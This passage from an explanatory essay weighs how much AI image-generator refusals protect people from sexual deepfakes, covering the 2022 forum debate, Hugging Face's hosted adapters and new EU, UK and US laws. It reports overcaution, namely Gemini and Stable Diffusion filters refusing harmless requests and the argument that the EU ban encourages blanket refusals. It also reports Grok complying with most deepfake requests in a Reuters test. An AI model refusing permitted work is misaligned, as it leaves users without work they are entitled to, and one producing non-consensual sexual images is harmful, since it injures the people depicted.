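Even skilled users take the easier tool when there is one. Grok made up 12.9% of the mentions of specific models in the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. Some people in those threads could have run a model at home but still talked about a hosted chatbot. So a permissive hosted tool can add to the output of the third group as well as the first, and a strict one would at least slow them down.

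### How far a few people can supply the rest

Technical difficulty protects fewer people when one person can do the difficult part for thousands of others. The evidence that this happens is strong for celebrities. A few thousand uploaders supplied adapters that were downloaded millions of times, and these adapters seem to have affected what people made. SDXL, the most common base for adapters shared on 4chan, accounted for 36.4% of the synthetic celebrity images there and 18.2% of the other synthetic images.

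It is much weaker for private people when someone has to request the deepfake. Somebody must first make an adapter of the classmate, and most strangers don't answer such requests. If asking on a message board were the only way to get a deepfake, that difficulty would protect ordinary people fairly well.

But skilled developers also supply unskilled users through apps and free web pages, and their tools can make a sexual deepfake of anyone from a single photograph. These tools are the main reason to doubt that one company's refusal does much to protect a schoolgirl. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports since 2023 of pupils using nudification tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries, with at least 600 known victims. This count includes only cases that became public, and it doesn't show how many pupils tried a mainstream chatbot first and then gave up.

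These studies also show a weakness in the earlier formula for images prevented, which treats every attempt as a separate user making one picture. In reality, some people make far more pictures than others. Suppose 90 people would each make one picture on impulse, and ten committed people would each make 50. If a refusal stopped all 90 but none of the ten, it would deter 90% of the makers but prevent only 90 of the 590 pictures, or 15%.

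Counting victims instead could make the refusal look better or worse. If each impulsive maker targets a different classmate and each committed one makes 50 pictures of the same ex-partner, the refusal protects 90 women out of 100. If the committed makers each target many people, it protects a much smaller share. One of the school cases involved more than 60 alleged victims.

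## How researchers, users, the public and lawmakers have responded

Besides the factual question of how many people a refusal protects, people disagree about whether that protection is worth the burden on everyone else. In 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew posted an essay blaming OpenAI and Stability AI for the spread of sexual deepfakes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry that AI could cause human extinction. The comments were mostly critical. Some of the positions people took there have since appeared in legislation.

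### Film, cameras and Photoshop

The essay set three conditions for releasing an AI system. Developers should narrow what it can do, limit who can use it, and publish a full account of its harms and benefits. Casper and his co-authors thought DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion did not meet the third condition. They granted that image generators were entertaining but saw no fundamental social benefit to weigh against the harm to victims.

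The first commenter replied that a critic in the 1910s could have rejected film on the same grounds, as entertainment that propagandists would abuse. The commenter argued that people spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on entertainment, so they must value it. The commenter also thought that keeping such models off the internet would require controls far out of proportion to the harm.

The essay's authors answered that film had obvious uses in teaching and communication. Another commenter said that image generators did too, and looked forward to slides with pictures instead of pages of text. The authors liked that idea, but suggested that a developer could avoid most of the risk by training a model for it on a much smaller collection, such as figures from scientific papers.

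The film comparison is a good argument against withholding a whole generator but a poor one against blocking sexual images of real people, because a generator with that block can still illustrate a lecture or a joke. Much of the 2022 dispute was about withholding whole generators, while most developers now block sexual images of real people.

One commenter pointed out that we punish voyeurs who use cameras without restricting cameras themselves. Another noted that people can already use Photoshop to fake pornography or banknotes. This commenter wanted laws that treat sexual deepfakes like other sexual assaults, and cited gene editing as a model, since society restricts what people do with it but lets scientists develop the technique. The same commenter suggested founding a think tank to lobby for these laws.

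The camera comparison fits open-weight models fairly well, because Stability AI can't see what people generate on their own computers, just as a camera maker can't see what its customers photograph. It doesn't fit hosted models, whose developers can check every request and image. If a camera maker had to develop every photograph itself, people would probably expect it to refuse some.

### Whether this deserves the name "safety"

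The first commenter also asked how many people were being harmed. The commenter thought that 100 a year would be regrettable but would matter less than the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Behind this is a complaint about how AI companies use the word "safety". They apply it both to preventing catastrophes and to refusing to draw nudes, so a company that is strict about nudity may look careful about everything else.

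Casper and his co-authors began by disputing the figure of 100 victims, citing a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online before the new generators existed. That study counted deepfakes, not victims, so it doesn't fully settle how many victims there were, but later evidence shows that 100 was far too low. The large site that closed in 2025 had hosted videos of 3,800 people, and the school cases that became public after 2023 involved at least 600 victims.

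A higher count doesn't settle the comparison, though. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who thinks extinction is even slightly likely can make almost any ordinary crime seem minor. That includes burglary, yet few people want the police to ignore burglaries until the risk of extinction has gone.

The more important question is whether work on one problem takes anything away from the other. Casper and colleagues argued that it didn't, because the habits that let sexual deepfakes spread (racing, copying and careless publication) would also make more powerful AI dangerous. A commenter agreed, saying that the danger from advanced AI depends on the least careful developer. Casper and colleagues added that dismissing sex crimes in this way would bring effective altruism bad publicity, which may be true but doesn't affect which problem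 is worse.

OpenAI's recent practice gives some support to both sides. The moderation layer for Images 2.5 screens for sexual deepfakes and dangerous biological content, so one system can do both. But staff time and public attention are limited, and a company can get a lot of credit for visible refusals while the public doesn't see how it handles graver risks.

Sexual deepfakes already harm people, so preventing them is safety in the ordinary sense. The complaint that blocking images isn't really about safety is fairer when it concerns lawful NSFW content. Refusing to draw an invented nude adult doesn't directly protect anyone, although the refusal may be a side effect of a filter that does. How a company handles either kind of image is poor evidence of how it would handle a model that could help someone make a weapon.

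### Clean hands

Another objection to developers' refusals is that they mainly protect the company. Casper and his co-authors came close to this view in 2022. They credited OpenAI with safeguards that worked on its own tool, but they thought that both companies' efforts were ineffective and that both claimed to be blameless while still profiting. They wanted the public to blame the companies as well as the people who made the pictures. They were also disappointed that *Last Week Tonight*, a popular American comedy programme, had covered AI images only as fun.

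The journalism site Transformer made a similar charge against Hugging Face in July 2025. Its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts the company's ethical image with the adapters it was hosting, dozens of which were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Company executives had written in *Teen Vogue* the year before that sexual deepfakes must end "for good". The files were still up more than a week after 404 Media reported on the re-uploaded Civitai models.

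Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it their addresses. It left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15, and it didn't ban the most prolific uploaders.

So concern for its reputation led the company to act, but only on some of the files a journalist had found. Meta withdrew its Instagram feature more quickly and completely, probably because the feature was well known and the criticism was widespread. A company that acts to protect its reputation may still protect people, but that motive only covers what the press notices, and reporters are less likely to notice an adapter of a woman with 9,000 followers than one of a film star.

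### Open models and their defenders

Not all defenders of open models oppose restrictions on sexual deepfakes. Kapoor and colleagues, who are often read as defenders of openness, found that open models had added substantially to this harm. Solaiman warned that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies. Free models also serve amateur artists who can't pay for a subscription or want to alter their own tools.

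AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, wants the EU to ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes and lack adequate safeguards. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published in April, asked for the law to define consent precisely, exclude people who don't exist, and require tools to ask for consent before depicting someone real. It also warned that overregulation could endanger open-source development. The group's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls the ban one of the few positive proposals in a package that the group otherwise thought would weaken existing protections.

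It fears that if developers of open models were liable for everything other people later did with them, only very large companies could take the risk. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a guide to the new EU rules, summarises the feared result as paralysed research and a market left to the corporations that already dominate it.

That is a serious objection to unlimited liability, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to filter training data or test a model before release. A developer can do either once, without monitoring anyone's computer.

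### Lawful nudity and the "moral police"

Users usually object when a filter blocks pictures that harm nobody. A painter may want a figure study, a sex educator an accurate diagram, and an adult performer promotional pictures of herself. A filter triggered by bare skin will block all three, so it restricts people whose work involves bodies far more than people who edit holiday photos.

It is unclear how often companies refuse to generate harmless pictures, because they publish far less about these refusals than about the forbidden pictures they fail to block. In one case, Stability AI loosened the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1 after admitting that the filter had removed too many harmless pictures.

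Google's users made similar complaints after an update to the Gemini app in late August 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that people found the app refusing ordinary creative writing, and that it flagged one user's question about converting a document as a security risk. The app's average rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

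This is weak evidence about nudity. The complaints cover all kinds of requests, angry users are more likely to leave reviews, and the site is anonymous and devoted to AI's faults. The AI Downside also cites a tester's report that Gemini's filters blocked harmless work while letting explicit pictures through, but the tester posted it on 9 August, before the update, so it can't describe the filters people complained about in September.

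Sam Altman took the users' side in October 2025, at least for text, when he said that OpenAI was not the "elected moral police of the world". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that he compared the plan to allow erotica to film ratings, which protect children and give adults more freedom. He called users' freedom an important part of the company's mission and said that OpenAI would still not allow content that harms others. Two months earlier, he had told an interviewer he was proud that the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, his example of something that would raise revenue but conflict with its long-term goals.

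He made the remark in reply to critics, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American anti-pornography campaign group, and the investor Mark Cuban. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and expected parents to stop their children from using ChatGPT at all. He also worried about psychological harm to young adults, since nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots would be. His doubt about keeping children out now looks stronger, because OpenAI's age estimates turned out to be wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests.

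Employees and investors then objected, and OpenAI shelved the feature. The OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the feature as a hazard because OpenAI stopped it before anyone outside the company could use it. A hazard is something that could plausibly have caused harm.

OpenAI had said it would continue to prohibit sexual deepfakes, and neither Altman nor these critics were arguing about them. With his "moral police" remark, Altman was responding to people who object to erotica involving consenting or fictional adults. It would be a bad answer to a woman whose photograph someone had altered to make her appear nude.

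### What the public thinks

Three opinions are easy to confuse: that it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake, that companies shouldn't let their tools make one, and that a company should withhold an image generator from everybody. A person may hold the first two without holding the third.

Some polling supports the first. In Thorn's 2024 survey of young Americans, 84% thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. The consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 British adults for the office of the police chief scientific adviser. In the results, published in November 2025, 13% saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and another 12% were neutral. Because this result combines creating with sharing, it may hide people who condemn posting a fake nude but don't mind one that stays on its maker's computer.

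Evidence on the second opinion is scarcer. During the argument over ChatGPT's adult mode, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a September 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, in which nearly one in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure suggests demand for such products, but it doesn't measure whether people think OpenAI should supply them, and it has nothing to do with pictures of real people.

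There seems to be no poll on whether companies should withhold image generators. A useful one would make clear what people stood to lose, for example by asking whether a company should keep a popular image editor off the market until it reliably refuses to undress people. Without such a question, nobody can claim that the public supports or opposes withholding a generator, because people who disapprove of sexual deepfakes could hold either view.

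### The EU's ban on the tools

An amendment to the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual deepfakes since 2 December 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. National governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward its own version. The Grok scandal happened between those two dates, and Köver credits it with the largest wave of public attention. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* names the Irish MEP Michael McNamara as the politician who led the measure through Parliament.

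European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected to how lawmakers introduced the ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that they rushed it and inserted it through the wrong process, when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. EDRi also criticised other parts of the same package for weakening safeguards.

A new ban in the AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

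The recitals, which explain how to read a regulation, are more revealing about what developers must do. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to a provider in two cases:

- The provider intends the system to make such material. This covers a nudification app.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. This can cover a general image generator or a chatbot.

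Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and results, and systems for detecting abuse. They set no maximum failure rate, so it's unclear whether a tool that fails on one in 200 hostile prompts would qualify. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

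In 2022, Casper and colleagues wanted companies to be held responsible for all the foreseeable consequences of their systems, including those of uses the companies hadn't approved. The EU's rule is milder, because a developer with good safeguards isn't liable merely because somebody got past them. But it still holds developers responsible for foreseeable misuse, rather than regulating only how people use the systems, as some commenters wanted.

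### What the ban leaves out

The EU's ban is narrower than most companies' own rules. It doesn't cover invented people, cartoonish bodies or artistic nudes that don't realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts. Medical images and virtual fitting rooms remain lawful under conditions. Sexual images of someone who has explicitly agreed also remain lawful, but a tool built to make them must have a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. An adult performer could lawfully use such a tool to make pictures of herself, which a general ban on nudity would prevent.

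It also leaves out realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so the ban may cover some bikini pictures. But it probably leaves out many of the images Grok made in January, which did more than anything else to bring the subject to public attention. Where the ban doesn't apply, a woman whose photograph someone has edited to show her in a bikini has to rely on other laws.

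Open-weight models were the hardest case. When judging a provider's safeguards, authorities must consider foreseeable ways around them that need no "significant technical modification". A filter that users can simply switch off, like the one Stability AI supplied in 2022, would have trouble passing. It is unclear from the recitals whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. If it does, a model trained without sexual images might pass even if fine-tuning can restore its ability to generate them.

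Köver explains that someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This rule answers AlgorithmWatch's objection and is fair to the original developer, but in practice it moves responsibility from a company that can be found to uploaders who are often anonymous.

Private users are also mostly outside the ban, because the AI Act's duties for users (whom it calls "deployers") don't apply to purely personal use. A company that used a generator to make sexual deepfakes would break the Act, but a boy who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home has to be dealt with under criminal law. A separate 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images.

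### Britain and the United States

British and American lawmakers first targeted the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. As of July 2025, Transformer noted, sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in both countries, but neither had explicitly banned distributing tools for making them.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The law covers both someone who requests a picture of his neighbour on a message board and the stranger who makes it. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools.

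The main American law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't require developers of image generators to build in safeguards. A bill called the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people responsible for the images.

| Rule | Latest confirmed step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
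| EU: AI Act ban | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Developers and suppliers of tools; professional users |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Commission questioned four services on 2 December 2026 | App stores, search engines, social networks |
| EU: 2024 directive | National laws due by June 2027 | People who share the images |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Enacted June 2025 | People who make or request the images |
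| UK: ban on nudification tools | Announced December 2025 | Makers and suppliers of tools |
| US: Take It Down Act | Removal duty in effect since May 2026 | People who publish; platforms that host user content |
| US: DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate in January 2026 | Would bind people who make or share the images |

The table shows a gap around sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, which neither develops most of the generators on its site nor publishes the resulting pictures. American politicians have so far responded with questions. In a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), dated 30 July, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviews image-editing pages before they go public, how many it had found that could make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed. She was responding to AI Forensics' audit, published two days earlier.

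According to press reports cited in the Joint Economic Committee letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan results across the whole site. Even if that is true, it may not excuse much, because the company could test the pages themselves, as AI Forensics' August prototype does, without reading anyone's prompts. In the letter, Hassan asked the company to describe its attempts and to reply by 20 August, but the letter does not require it to change anything.

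### What a legal duty adds to voluntary restraint

Unlike voluntary restraint, a law can bind a developer's competitors. In the earlier example, a developer blocked 950 attempts but prevented only 95 images, because 90% of the blocked users succeeded with another tool. If new rules led more tools to refuse and that share fell to 70%, the same block would prevent 285 images.

Voluntary measures can also raise the legal standard for every company. Because the EU judges safeguards against the state of the art, each improvement at OpenAI or Google makes it harder for a rival to argue that a weaker system is adequate. In Reuters' January test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request while Grok complied with most, which embarrassed xAI. Under the new rules, a similar comparison using nude images could be evidence in a case against a company.

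Legal duties are also harder to abandon than voluntary policies. OpenAI voluntarily shelved its plans for erotica, and Meta voluntarily withdrew a likeness feature within days of launching it. A company can't reverse a legal ban just because its investors change their minds. It could stop selling in Europe, but few large developers would give up that market for the sake of sexual deepfakes.

The same law could make blanket refusals more common. A provider risks a heavy fine if it allows a sexual deepfake but no penalty under this ban if it refuses a lawful figure study, so the safest way to comply is to refuse both. The exemptions for art and consensual images allow companies to offer those uses but do not require them to. When artists object to today's filters, their critics and the companies may cite the law to defend them.

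The ban's effect depends largely on enforcement, which national authorities and the EU's AI Office share. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is responsible. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for all its AI duties. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so some of the uncertainty about open models may not last long.

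The Commission has also questioned the services through which people find nudification tools. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The recipients, which do not include Hugging Face, must explain how they assess the risk and what they do to keep such apps away from users, including children. This is sensible, given how many of the makers in Thorn's survey had used an app store.

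### The first day of the ban

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone.

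Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, told reporters, "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras." Her frustration is understandable, but a single afternoon is too short to test enforcement, because regulators need time to investigate and issue fines. The disappearance of all ten sites would also prove little if their visitors had moved to another site.

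Parliament and the national governments had approved the ban five months earlier, and many campaigners welcomed it. Their support shows what they want the ban to achieve. Finding out whether it achieves that will require comparing European visits to nudification sites of every size, including new ones, with the figures from October.
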